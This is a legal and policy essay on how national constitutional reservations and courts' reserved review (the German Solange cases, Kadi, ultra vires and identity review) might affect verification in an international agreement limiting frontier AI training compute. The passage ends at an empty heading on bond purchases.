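# Conditional Deference and National Constitutional Reservations in International Agreements on Frontier AI

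## What conditional deference and constitutional reservations are

Conditional deference is the practice of following an outside body's decisions by default while stated conditions hold. States behave this way toward international courts, trade tribunals and arms inspectorates. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, lets European Union law prevail over German statutes in ordinary cases, but can still refuse an EU act that exceeds the powers Germany handed over. When a state draws such a condition from its own constitution, lawyers often call it a constitutional reservation, a loose term for several legal devices with quite different effects.

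A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the two. Suppose a dozen states agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and set up an inspectorate to check compliance. One of them, Norland, always admits the inspectors. In the fifth year, the inspectors suspect that a Norland company is hiding part of a training run, and they order the government to seize a laptop from an engineer's home. Norland's constitution forbids searching a home without a judge's warrant. The engineer sues, and the constitutional court forbids the government to carry out the order. The government obeys the court, apologises to the inspectorate, and continues to give inspectors access to the data centres.

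Norland has deferred conditionally. Whether it has also broken the agreement depends on the device behind its refusal.

| Device | Where it comes from | Who can rely on it | Norland's refusal under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty reservation | A statement Norland makes on joining | Norland, and other parties in their dealings with Norland | Lawful, if the reservation is valid |
| Exception in the treaty | The text all parties agreed | Every party | Lawful, if the exception covers home searches |
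| Reserved review | Norland's constitution, statutes or case law | Norland alone | A breach |
| Right to withdraw | The agreement itself, or general treaty law | Any party with a right to leave | A breach until the withdrawal takes effect |

A treaty reservation is a statement a state makes when it joins a treaty, excluding or changing the effect of some of the terms for itself. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) defines reservations to include any such statement "however phrased or named", so a government cannot escape the rules on reservations by calling its text a declaration or an understanding. Norland could have made a reservation when it ratified, stating that it would not accept searches of private homes, but it could not add one in year five.

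An exception is written into the treaty itself and is available to every party. The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking has one that closely fits Norland's problem. The convention requires states to make possession of drugs for personal use a crime, but only subject to their constitutional principles and the basic concepts of their legal systems. Some governments have relied on those words to defend drug consumption rooms. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, disputes their reading but has no power to settle the question. When a treaty contains an exception, the dispute is therefore about whether its wording covers a state's refusal, rather than whether the state may refuse at all.

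Reserved review is the power a state keeps, usually through its courts, to check an international decision and refuse to apply it. Norland's court used this power, but the other eleven parties never agreed to it. They may have known about it, since constitutions are public, but that doesn't mean they accepted Norland's constitution as a limit on the treaty.

Withdrawal is the least selective of the four, because a state that leaves normally has to leave the whole treaty. Bolivia, however, used withdrawal to avoid just one part of the 1961 drug convention, its prohibition on the traditional chewing of coca leaf. It had made no suitable reservation when it joined, so it left the convention and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation for coca.

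"Reservation clause" is a broader term for any provision in a treaty, or in a national law implementing it, that lets a state withhold compliance on stated national grounds.

### What the Vienna Convention allows

The Vienna Convention is a treaty that sets rules for other treaties. A conference adopted it in 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

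Articles 19 to 23 of the Convention govern reservations. A state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is "incompatible with the object and purpose of the treaty". Norland's statement about homes would probably be allowed, but a statement exempting every data centre run by the armed forces would probably not be if the treaty's purpose is to find hidden training runs. The Convention does not name a body to apply this test, so in practice much of the judgment falls to the other parties when they accept or object to a reservation.

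The other parties' responses to a reservation can leave different rules in force between different pairs of states. Suppose Norland joins the agreement with a reservation that excludes home searches. Eastmark raises no objection for twelve months, which counts as acceptance, so neither state can insist on a home search in the other. Sudland objects but still wants treaty relations with Norland. The home-search rule then does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, which leaves Sudland in about the same position as Eastmark. Westia objects and declares that it will have no treaty with Norland, so the agreement does not apply between those two states. The reservation does not change the agreement among Eastmark, Sudland and Westia.

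These rules suit treaties that work as bundles of bargains between pairs of states, but they suit an inspectorate badly. Inspectors cannot enter a home in Norland on behalf of Westia while staying out of it on behalf of Eastmark. Losing the reciprocal right to search homes abroad also does little to discourage a reservation by a state that never cared about that right. Two stricter rules in Article 20 partly address these problems. Where only a few states negotiated and each one's consent depends on the whole treaty applying among all of them, every party must accept a reservation. Where the treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent organ must accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. An agreement on frontier AI, with few essential parties and a new inspectorate, could fall under either rule.

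States must put reservations and objections in writing. A state that makes a reservation when it signs must confirm it when it ratifies. A state may withdraw a reservation at any time without the consent of the states that accepted it.

When no reservation or exception covers a refusal, Article 27 bars the party from invoking its internal law, including its constitution, to justify failing to perform the treaty. Norland's government can tell the inspectorate that its highest court left it no choice, but that is not a legal defence.

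Yet the court's judgment stands in Norland. The Vienna Convention governs what states owe one another, not which rule a national judge must apply when a treaty conflicts with a constitution, and constitutions differ on this. In some countries courts set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty, while in others a later statute overrides the treaty. A constitutional court takes its authority from the constitution and will rarely put a treaty above it, whereas an international tribunal takes its authority from the treaty and treats the constitution as a fact about the state. Neither can annul the other's ruling, so domestic law can require a refusal that breaches the treaty.

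Canada provides a similar example, involving a parliament rather than a court. In 2018 it legalised the sale of cannabis for recreational use, which the UN drug conventions forbid, and the government acknowledged the conflict. The statute is valid in Canada because Parliament may legislate against a treaty, but Canada is still in breach of the conventions.

The consequences of a breach depend on its seriousness. Norland would have to end the violation and make some form of reparation to the other parties. If the refusal defeated a provision essential to the agreement's purpose, they could treat it as a material breach under Article 60. They could then suspend or end the agreement by unanimous decision, and a party specially affected by the breach could suspend it between itself and Norland. Denying inspectors access to one laptop would hardly justify such steps, but a court ruling that closed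 every data centre to them might.

Article 46 provides a single narrow exception to the rule against pleading national law. A state may claim that its consent was never valid if it gave that consent in violation of its own rules on who may conclude treaties. The violation must concern a rule of fundamental importance and be manifest, meaning evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. If Norland's constitution plainly required a parliamentary vote and the president ratified without one, Norland might have a case. A rule about warrants does not concern the power to make treaties, so Article 46 does not help Norland with the laptop. Under Article 45, a state also loses an otherwise good claim if it acquiesces in the treaty after learning the facts, and Norland's four years of welcoming inspectors looks like acquiescence.

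If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must give at least twelve months' notice and meet all its treaty obligations during that time.

Norland's government would probably first ask a judge for a warrant. Much conditional deference works like this in practice, with officials looking for a way to satisfy both the inspectorate and the constitution before anyone has to refuse.

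### What an agreement on frontier AI would ask of states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the large computing clusters that train them. Verification means the ways parties check that others are keeping an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why most verification proposals start from computing power, or "compute". Developers cannot yet reliably show outsiders what goes on inside a model, but chips are easier to check. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, in buildings that use a great deal of power, and outsiders can count them. According to the brief, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a register of chips would need only a few firms to cooperate.

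An agreement would therefore probably cap the compute used in any single training run, or require approval above some threshold. States would declare how many AI chips they hold and where, and admit inspectors to check the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology version that could start at once, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras so that none leave unnoticed. In the advisory board's brief, a developer also notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips checks that notice before switching them on.

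Training can be spread over many sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a prohibited run. Inspectors worried about cheating by a well-funded government would therefore want to see fairly small facilities as well as giant ones, and to interview employees. Each additional site or interview is another point at which an order could conflict with a constitutional rule on searches, trade secrets or compelled testimony.

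How much intrusion an agreement needs depends on the technology. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before use, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing tools. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This matters for reservations because the less that can be verified remotely from chips, the more an agreement relies on foreigners entering facilities, which courts and security ministries are most likely to refuse. The advisory board expects resistance on these grounds from actors who see verification as a threat to the security of their systems or as meddling in domestic affairs.

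### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

No binding international agreement covers frontier AI safety. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on training. In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues concluded in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that progress toward binding rules had stalled and that restarting it might take a major crisis.

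At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying compliance (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He said it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026).

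After a three-day summit that month, Washington and Beijing announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) counts these among the useful steps at a meeting without major breakthroughs. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that by 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An incident channel does not require either government to obey anyone, so it raises no question of reservations.

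The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has published, goes into more detail. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, independent testing and faster reporting of incidents. However, "competent national authorities" establish or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. The signatories only recognised the value of exploring whether a joint mechanism for reporting incidents would help.

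American policy has moved toward agreements with companies. At the end of September, six firms, including Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted a White House plan for audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, places their commitments within a self-regulatory framework. On 6 December, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These commitments are not a treaty in the Vienna Convention's sense, which requires a written agreement between states under international law, and the auditors the companies hire answer to no other state.

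Researchers have gone further than their governments. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, set out how the two countries might turn safety commitments into claims that each could check. It adds that any workable arrangement will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

Nobody can observe how reservations affect a binding agreement on frontier AI. The evidence has to come from the European Union, the human rights courts, the World Trade Organization and arms inspections, and people disagree about what it shows. Defenders of reserved review argue that an international body acts more carefully and gains more acceptance when national courts can refuse to follow its decisions. Critics answer that the parties no longer share a common rule once each may refuse it on its own grounds.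 Others think the effect depends on the limits that negotiators write into the treaty, especially who decides whether a refusal is justified and what the refusing state must offer instead.

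## The case that reserved review makes international authority better

Most defenders of reserved review want international bodies to have a good deal of authority, but worry about how those bodies use it. International organisations make decisions that affect individuals, such as freezing a bank account, and many of them answer to no independent court. If national judges apply those decisions whatever they contain, governments can do together what their constitutions forbid each of them to do alone. But common rules won't survive for long if judges test every decision against their own constitution. The defenders therefore propose that a national court check the organisation's decisions only until the organisation has adequate checks of its own, and that the court say in advance what would count as adequate.

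The model for this is a series of German cases about maize, mushrooms and bananas.

### The "as long as" cases

In August 1967 Internationale Handelsgesellschaft, a grain trader in Frankfurt, got a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal by the end of the year. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, made exporters pay a deposit, which they lost if they shipped less than the licence stated. The deposit gave officials managing grain prices reliable figures on trade. Then the German finance ministry brought back a levy that made the exports unprofitable. The company shipped about 11,500 tonnes, and a German agency kept 17,026 marks of its deposit. The company sued, arguing that the scheme violated its freedom of occupation under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. *Solange I in the Mirror of Time* (Lang, 2025) follows the dispute through the federal archives.

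The Community's treaties contained no list of fundamental rights. The Frankfurt Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice (ECJ), the Community's court, whether the scheme was lawful. In December 1970 the ECJ upheld it. It also ruled that Community law prevails even over national constitutions, though the questions did not require it to. In return it promised to protect fundamental rights itself, as unwritten general principles of Community law. The Frankfurt judges did not accept the ruling and put the same question to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

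The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974), decided by five votes to three, required German judges who thought that a Community rule violated fundamental rights to ask the ECJ first. If its answer did not satisfy them, they could bring the rule to the Constitutional Court, as long as the Community had no catalogue of rights that a parliament had adopted and that matched the German one. The case is known as *Solange I*, from the German for "as long as".

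The Basic Law let Germany transfer powers to international institutions. But as Mayer explains in *A Parallel Legal Universe* (2025), the majority held that such a transfer could not alter the constitution's basic structure, which included its section on rights, without a formal amendment. The majority acknowledged that the ECJ's rulings had been friendly to rights so far, but because case law can change, they thought only a written catalogue of rights offered certainty. They also objected that the Community had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers. The three dissenters thought that Germany had given up this kind of review when it joined the Community, and that it would break up the unity of Community law.

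The court claimed less power than it could have, leaving the validity of Community rules to the ECJ and reviewing only whether German authorities could apply them. The dissenters thought this distinction was just a choice of words, but Lang points out that a rule German authorities may not apply still binds everyone in the other member states. The court then reviewed the deposit scheme and found nothing wrong with it, so the company lost its money.

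Twelve years later, a company that wanted to import preserved mushrooms challenged Community restrictions before the same court, after the ECJ had upheld them. The ruling, *Solange II*, reversed the default. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 22 October 1986* (1986), the Community now provided protection essentially equivalent to what the Basic Law required, so the court would stop reviewing Community rules against German rights as long as this remained generally true. Alter (2025), in *So Long as We Are a Constitutional Democracy*, observes that the court retreated well before the Community had fulfilled its 1974 conditions. The Community had had a directly elected parliament since 1979, but it still had no catalogue of rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding only in 2009.

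The banana case put the burden of proof on those who challenge Community law in the German courts. A 1993 Community regulation restricted banana imports, which hurt German companies that traded in cheaper Latin American fruit. They lost before the ECJ, carried on in the German courts, and persuaded the Frankfurt Administrative Court to refer the regulation to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected the referral. The Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000* (2000) state that such a case is inadmissible from the outset unless the challenger shows in detail that European protection of rights has generally fallen below the *Solange II* standard.

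| | *Solange I* (1974) | *Solange II* (1986) | Banana decision (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The German court reviews Community rules on referral | No review | No review |
| What would change the default | A written catalogue of rights that matches Germany's | A general decline in European protection | A general decline in European protection |
| Whether one violation is enough to obtain a remedy | Yes | No | No |
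| Who carries the burden | The Community, which must reach the standard | Not spelled out | The challenger, in detail and at the outset |

Suppose the ECJ makes a plain mistake about one importer's property rights. In 1974 the importer could hope that the Constitutional Court would correct it. Under the banana decision the importer would have to compare European with German protection and show, for instance, that the ECJ had stopped examining altogether whether restrictions on property were proportionate. Some individual injustices will therefore go without a remedy in Germany. In exchange, the European institutions do not have to defend every act twice, and they know they would lose this deference if their standards fell too far, though the court never said exactly how far. Alter thinks this undefined threshold makes about as little sense as the original demand for a catalogue, but she approves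 of where the sequence of cases led.

### Whether the pressure worked

The defenders' main historical claim is that *Solange I* made the ECJ take fundamental rights seriously. But the ECJ had already referred to fundamental rights as part of Community law in *Stauder* in November 1969, in the maize case in 1970, and in *Nold* on 14 May 1974, fifteen days before the German ruling. For this reason Ulrich Everling, a German former judge of the ECJ, called the causal story a legend. He added that the ECJ's judges answered to all the member states, and that threats from one country's court tended to be counterproductive. The legal scholars Giacomo Delledonne and Federico Fabbrini have more recently called the story a "founding myth".

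William Phelan, who defends the story, replies that the pressure began before 1974. The Italian constitutional court in 1965 and the German one in 1967 had left open whether they would check Community law against national rights. Robert Lecourt, the ECJ's president at the time of the maize case, later explained that his court had needed to guard against a breach of those rights or a rupture in the unity of Community law. The Italian court reserved a power of review in its *Frontini* judgment of December 1973, as Avbelj notes in *Solange I Between Constitutional Mimesis and Originality* (2025). On this account, *Solange I* was the strongest in a series of warnings, and the ECJ had been responding to them from the start.

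Lang agrees with Phelan and adds that the early rulings contained little besides the promise. In the maize case the ECJ proclaimed its respect for fundamental rights, then defended the deposit scheme without working out which right was at stake or how the scheme harmed the company. By 1974 the ECJ's judges had good reason to expect trouble in Germany. Pierre Pescatore, the judge who had prepared the maize ruling, recalled in 2003 that Lecourt had asked him to win over Walter Seuffert, who presided over the German case. The two judges talked at length at a meeting of magistrates, but Pescatore failed to persuade him. *Nold*, decided just before the German ruling, was the first case in which the ECJ also drew on the European Convention on Human Rights.

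The evidence is firmer for what happened after *Solange I*. The European Parliament spent a year studying the ruling's consequences, and in 1977 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission issued a joint declaration on fundamental rights. The historian Bill Davies has traced the idea for the declaration to a conversation between the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and Gerhard Reischl, a German adviser to the ECJ, about how to satisfy the Constitutional Court. In 1979 a German administrative court sent the ECJ *Hauer*, a case about a winegrower, and said it would go to the Constitutional Court next. The ECJ cited the joint declaration and examined the winegrower's rights much more closely than it had examined rights in any earlier case.

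Fundamental rights were already part of Community law before *Solange I*, but the ruling probably helped turn a general promise into actual review. Its effect on politicians is fairly well documented. Its effect on the ECJ's judges has to be inferred from timing and tone, because they deliberate in secret and the personal files of the German judges will stay closed for about another decade. Phelan's argument is also hard to disprove, since it attributes rulings from both before and after the threat to pressure. Farahat and Violante (2025), in *Promoting European Constitutionalism*, think it fair to say that *Solange I* pushed European rights protection further, but find it hard to establish whether it forced the ECJ's hand or mainly worked through politics. The ECJ also had its own reasons to want to review rights, since a court that protects them has a stronger claim to the last word.

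### The theory behind it

Constitutional pluralism developed around these cases. Its supporters accept that the ECJ and the national constitutional courts each claim the last word, and they see no need to choose between them. In the 1990s the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that several legal systems can overlap in one territory, each with its own highest authority and none subordinate to the others, and that judges in each should interpret their own law to avoid conflicts. Miguel Poiares Maduro, a Portuguese lawyer who later advised the ECJ as an Advocate General, compared the result to counterpoint, in which separate melodies harmonise though none of them leads. But he argued that a national court departing from EU law should give a reason that every other national court could also use, which rules out a mere preference for its own country's rules.

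Mattias Kumm, a German legal theorist, puts more weight on deference. He argues that national courts should presume that EU law applies, and refuse it only when it violates a clear and specific commitment that is essential to the national constitution. In *Re-Examining Solange I*, Lang, Kovács and Kumm (2025) compare the 1974 ruling with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down statutes. They argue that *Solange I* played the same role for constitutionalism beyond the state. Institutions beyond the state would have to meet constitutional standards before their acts took effect domestically, and courts as well as governments would judge whether they did. Avbelj also reads the ruling as constructive. In his account, the German judges were trying to raise the quality of Community law until it deserved to prevail, not to recover power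 for Germany.

Joseph Weiler, a scholar of EU law, described the relationship less warmly, comparing the standoff between the courts to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower will strike first because both would be ruined. If the German court refused to apply a Community act, other national courts might follow, and the common legal order could unravel. If the ECJ ignored national constitutions, it would invite such refusals. The threat therefore restrains both sides as long as neither carries it out.

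Weiler's comparison is less comforting than the musical one, but probably more accurate about what keeps the peace. It also shows a weakness, because deterrence needs both sides to have something to lose, and a national court that would be happy to see the common system fail has very little to lose. Menéndez (2018), in *The Past of an Illusion*, treats the crises Europe has gone through since the theory of pluralism took shape as an empirical shock to it.

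Alter once explained *Solange I* as a court protecting its own power, but she now calls the strategy behind it a "gold standard". She means the whole sequence, in which the court names a concern and sets a condition, public argument follows, the institutions change, and the court relaxes its review without giving up its power. She thinks the German court has largely stopped doing this since about 2010. Its newer tools are ultra vires review, which tests whether an EU body has exceeded its powers, and identity review, which tests whether an EU act touches the unchangeable core of the constitution. Lang objects that these tools offer no reward, because nothing the EU does will persuade the court to check less.

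Alter's example is a 2015 German decision on European arrest warrants, which EU states use to hand suspects over to one another. The court could have named the safeguards it wanted and promised to defer once the EU supplied them. Instead, as she reads the decision, it declared criminal law an inviolable part of Germany's identity. She also finds no aim of improving rights or democracy in the rest of the court's recent resistance, including its 2020 ruling against a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. Even for a sympathetic critic, then, reserved review improves an institution only when the reviewing court asks for something the institution can provide.

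### Kadi and the UN sanctions lists

The ECJ later treated the United Nations much as the German court had treated the ECJ. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Every state had to freeze the listed people's assets, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence or gave him a hearing. Only a government could ask the committee to remove a name, and any one member could block the removal.

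Kadi sued in the EU courts. The lower court dismissed his case in 2005, reasoning that because the UN Charter overrides other treaties, EU judges could check the sanctions only against the few norms that bind even the Security Council, such as the ban on torture. The ECJ reversed this on 3 September 2008. Using the German technique, it left the international decision alone and reviewed the EU regulation that carried it out. It held that the regulation violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to judicial protection and to property, and annulled it as far as it applied to him. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair the procedure. Maduro, by then Advocate General, had advised the court to annul. He had also written that an independent UN tribunal offering genuine judicial control might have released the EU from the duty to review, which restates the *Solange*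 condition.

The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again that November. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who receives requests for removal, questions governments about the evidence and reports to the committee. The committee could still keep a name if one member insisted. In September 2010 the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, annulled Kadi's second listing and found that the new office was no substitute for judicial review. In June 2011 the Security Council strengthened the office. When the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it now comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the matter to the Council.

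Kadi applied through the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him in October 2012. The EU case continued, though he had little left at stake. On 18 July 2013 the ECJ upheld the annulment. It held that judges must check that at least one of the reasons for a listing is specific and supported by evidence, and that none of the allegations against Kadi met that standard.

Both Alter and Benvenisti (2025), in *When Solange I Met Neubauer*, credit *Kadi* with the UN reform. Benvenisti adds that several national courts had already read Security Council resolutions narrowly to protect people on the lists, and that their judgments seem to have persuaded the ECJ to act. The dates support this account better than they support the story about *Solange I*. The Security Council created the office fifteen months after the first judgment and strengthened it nine months after the General Court found it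 inadequate. In the 2009 resolution, the Council acknowledged legal challenges to the sanctions. The remedy also matches the judges' objection that nobody independent looked at the evidence.

The Council had begun its reforms before the ECJ ruled. In 2006 it had set up an office to which people on any of its lists could send requests for removal, and in June 2008, about two months before the first *Kadi* judgment, it had ordered the committee to publish summaries of its reasons. A group of governments had lobbied for fairer procedures for years, but *Kadi* probably took the reform further than they could have alone. Britain and France held permanent seats on the Council and were then both members of the EU, so they had to consider that courts might stop them from enforcing the Council's sanctions.

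The reform was also incomplete. The Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and people on the Council's other sanctions lists must use the office set up in 2006, which has no comparable power over the outcome. In 2013 the ECJ still found that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection, and EU courts continue to review the listings. *Kadi* therefore resembles *Solange I* without a *Solange II*, because the pressure improved the organisation but national and regional courts did not start deferring to it.

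### Whose courts have leverage

Benvenisti generalises from these cases to every organisation whose decisions affect constitutional rights. He argues that international law developed on the belief that such bodies were impartial and needed no discipline. They are immune from national courts, read their own mandates broadly and seldom have meaningful internal review. They have tended to acquire such review when outside courts seemed likely to intervene. The World Bank set up a tribunal for its employees once it became clear that staff might challenge its employment policies in national courts. In 1997 a French appeal court refused to accept the immunity of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in an employment dispute. Athletes' lawsuits have led the Court of Arbitration for Sport to change its procedures, though later judgments still found them inadequate.

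He argues that a lawsuit makes officials give public reasons and gives reliable information to parliaments and voters, who otherwise learn little about bodies run by ministries and diplomats. This argument does not depend on judges knowing better than the organisation. A lawsuit can even help the government it embarrasses, because its negotiators can tell the other members that their court will not let them carry out an unfair decision.

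Benvenisti accepts that some judges will use the power of review to favour their own country. His remedy is for a court reviewing an international decision to weigh how refusing to follow it would affect people abroad. He draws this from *Neubauer*, a 2021 climate case in which Germany's constitutional court accepted that people in Bangladesh and Nepal could invoke rights under the Basic Law. He admits that American courts mostly do not extend constitutional rights to foreigners outside the country, which matters a great deal for any agreement that has to cover American AI companies.

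One objection is that only the courts of powerful states can use reserved review effectively. Germany was the Community's largest economy, and the EU is a market that few can ignore. If the constitutional court of a small state had issued *Solange I*, the European Parliament would hardly have spent a year on it. Benvenisti answers that courts can act together. They read one another's judgments, and an organisation that could punish one defiant country would struggle to punish ten. Lang and colleagues find some version of the *Solange* approach in Italian and French rulings as well as in *Kadi*. This is evidence of imitation, though most of it comes from European courts that already work within one legal system.

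The cases suggest that a court has leverage over an organisation that needs something within the court's reach. UNESCO has its headquarters in Paris and the World Bank in Washington, and sports arbitration relies on national courts to respect its awards. An AI inspectorate would need access to chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that run them, so even a small state could have leverage, and Taiwan's courts would matter far more than the island's size suggests. The courts of a state with no large data centres could refuse every order with little effect on the inspectorate. A version of the objection therefore still applies, because judicial pressure would come mainly from the states whose training runs the agreement exists to control, and it would tend to correct the faults that trouble those states.

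### What an AI inspectorate would have to supply

Norland's constitutional court blocked the seizure of the engineer's laptop because no judge had issued a warrant. A court that followed the German example would also have to say what it wanted changed. It might rule that Norland's authorities would search homes for the inspectorate only with a national warrant until the inspectorate had an independent judge to approve the searches. After that, Norland would comply unless somebody showed that the inspectorate's protection of private homes had generally declined. The other parties would then know which defect to repair. If the court instead ruled that the presence of foreign inspectors violated Norland's sovereignty, no change of procedure could satisfy it.

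Reserved review also improves an international body only if someone has the power to correct the defects that national courts identify. The ECJ could change its own case law, and the Security Council could create the Ombudsperson by resolution. An AI agreement that set out every detail of inspection in the treaty text would need a new round of ratifications to add a judge, and one reluctant parliament could turn Norland's temporary condition into a permanent refusal. Negotiators who wanted the benefits of reserved review would have to let the inspectorate's governing body amend its procedures by vote.

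Repair takes time, but delay did unusually little harm in the European cases. Twelve years passed between *Solange I* and *Solange II*, and the German court never blocked a Community rule on fundamental rights grounds in that time. Delay would matter more for frontier AI, where a prohibited training run could finish within months and an engineer can wipe a laptop in minutes. The ECJ dealt with a similar danger in 2008, when it annulled Kadi's listing but kept his assets frozen so that he could not move them while the EU corrected its procedure. Norland's court could likewise order the police to seal the laptop until a judge had decided on the warrant.

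## The case that reserved review breaks common rules

Even a clearly stated condition from Norland's court could damage the agreement, because the other eleven parties have constitutions too. Eastmark's judges might protect company records from foreign inspectors, and Westia's might bar inspectors from any building the army uses. Each limit might be reasonable on its own. But a training project spread over the three countries could keep its laptops in Norland homes, its records in Eastmark and its chips on a Westian base, and the inspectors could not tell whether it had broken the cap.

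The ECJ has objected to national exceptions on similar grounds since 1964. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, had refused to pay an electricity bill because he thought that the nationalisation of Italy's power companies broke the Community treaty. A few months before the ECJ ruled on his case, Italy's constitutional court had held that a later statute overrode the treaty. The ECJ disagreed, reasoning that if states could override Community law with later statutes, that law would vary from state to state and the treaty would fail in its aims. This rule, that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, is known as primacy. In *Foto-Frost* (1987) the ECJ added that national judges may find a Community act valid, but only the ECJ may declare one invalid.

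Nagy (2023) explains in *The Rebellion of Constitutional Courts* that national courts accept the primacy of EU law in ordinary cases but disagree with the ECJ about where it comes from. The ECJ derives it from EU law itself, while most constitutional courts derive it from the national constitution, which authorised the transfer of powers and therefore sets its limits. On that view there could be 27 different sets of limits. The treaties don't settle the matter. Governments dropped a primacy clause when they negotiated the Lisbon Treaty and attached a declaration recalling the ECJ's case law. Nagy concludes that the real dispute is over who decides what the treaties mean when a national court thinks the ECJ has misread them.

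Federico Fabbrini, who sides with the ECJ, defends primacy as a guarantee of equality among the member states. Each government accepted the common rules in return for the same promise from the others, so a state whose court can suspend a rule keeps the benefit of those promises while taking back part of its own. The problem is worse when the state is large. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, carries out the largest share of the euro area's bond purchases, so a German refusal can threaten a whole programme, while a Maltese one would hardly affect it.

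R. Daniel Kelemen, an American political scientist, argues that a country facing a real conflict between EU law and its constitution should amend the constitution, persuade the other members to change the EU rule, or leave the EU. He does not accept that it can disobey the rule and remain a member. In 2019 he and Laurent Pech, a scholar of EU law, warned that the governments of Hungary and Poland were already using the theory of constitutional pluralism to shield their attacks on the courts. When independent judges refuse an EU act in good faith, they set respectable precedents that a government with obedient judges can also cite.

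### Ultra vires and identity review

The EU may act only where the member states have given it power, a principle called conferral, and ultra vires review lets national courts enforce this limit. The German Federal Constitutional Court claimed this power in its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, it developed identity review, which protects the constitution's unchangeable core. It relied on Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which protects human dignity and democracy, among other things, from any amendment.

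In the case of the engineer's laptop, Norland's court could raise an ultra vires objection, that the treaty gave the inspectors no power over homes. The parties could resolve it by amending the treaty. If the court held instead that the privacy of the home belonged to the unchangeable core of Norland's constitution, amending the treaty would not resolve the conflict. *Domestic Judicial Non-Application of International Law in a Comparative Constitutional Law Perspective* (Lattanzi, 2025) draws a comparable distinction for international law in general, between refusals on formal grounds, such as a missing statute, and refusals because a rule's content conflicts with the constitution's basic values.

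In *Honeywell*, decided on 6 July 2010, the German court set strict conditions for ultra vires review. A German statute had let employers freely hire workers aged 52 and over on fixed-term contracts. In *Mangold* (2005), the ECJ found an unwritten ban on age discrimination in the general principles of Community law and told German judges to set the statute aside. A worker won his case on this basis, and his employer, a Honeywell subsidiary, complained that the ECJ had invented the ban and so exceeded its powers.

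The Constitutional Court rejected the complaint. It said it would declare an EU act ultra vires only after the ECJ had had a chance to rule on the question through a preliminary reference, the procedure national judges use to ask the ECJ about EU law. The breach also had to be manifest and structurally significant, meaning that it shifted power noticeably from the member states to the EU. The court added that the ECJ was entitled to some tolerance for error. A dissenting judge thought the majority had made the test too hard to meet, and for a decade he seemed to be right.

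### The bond purchases

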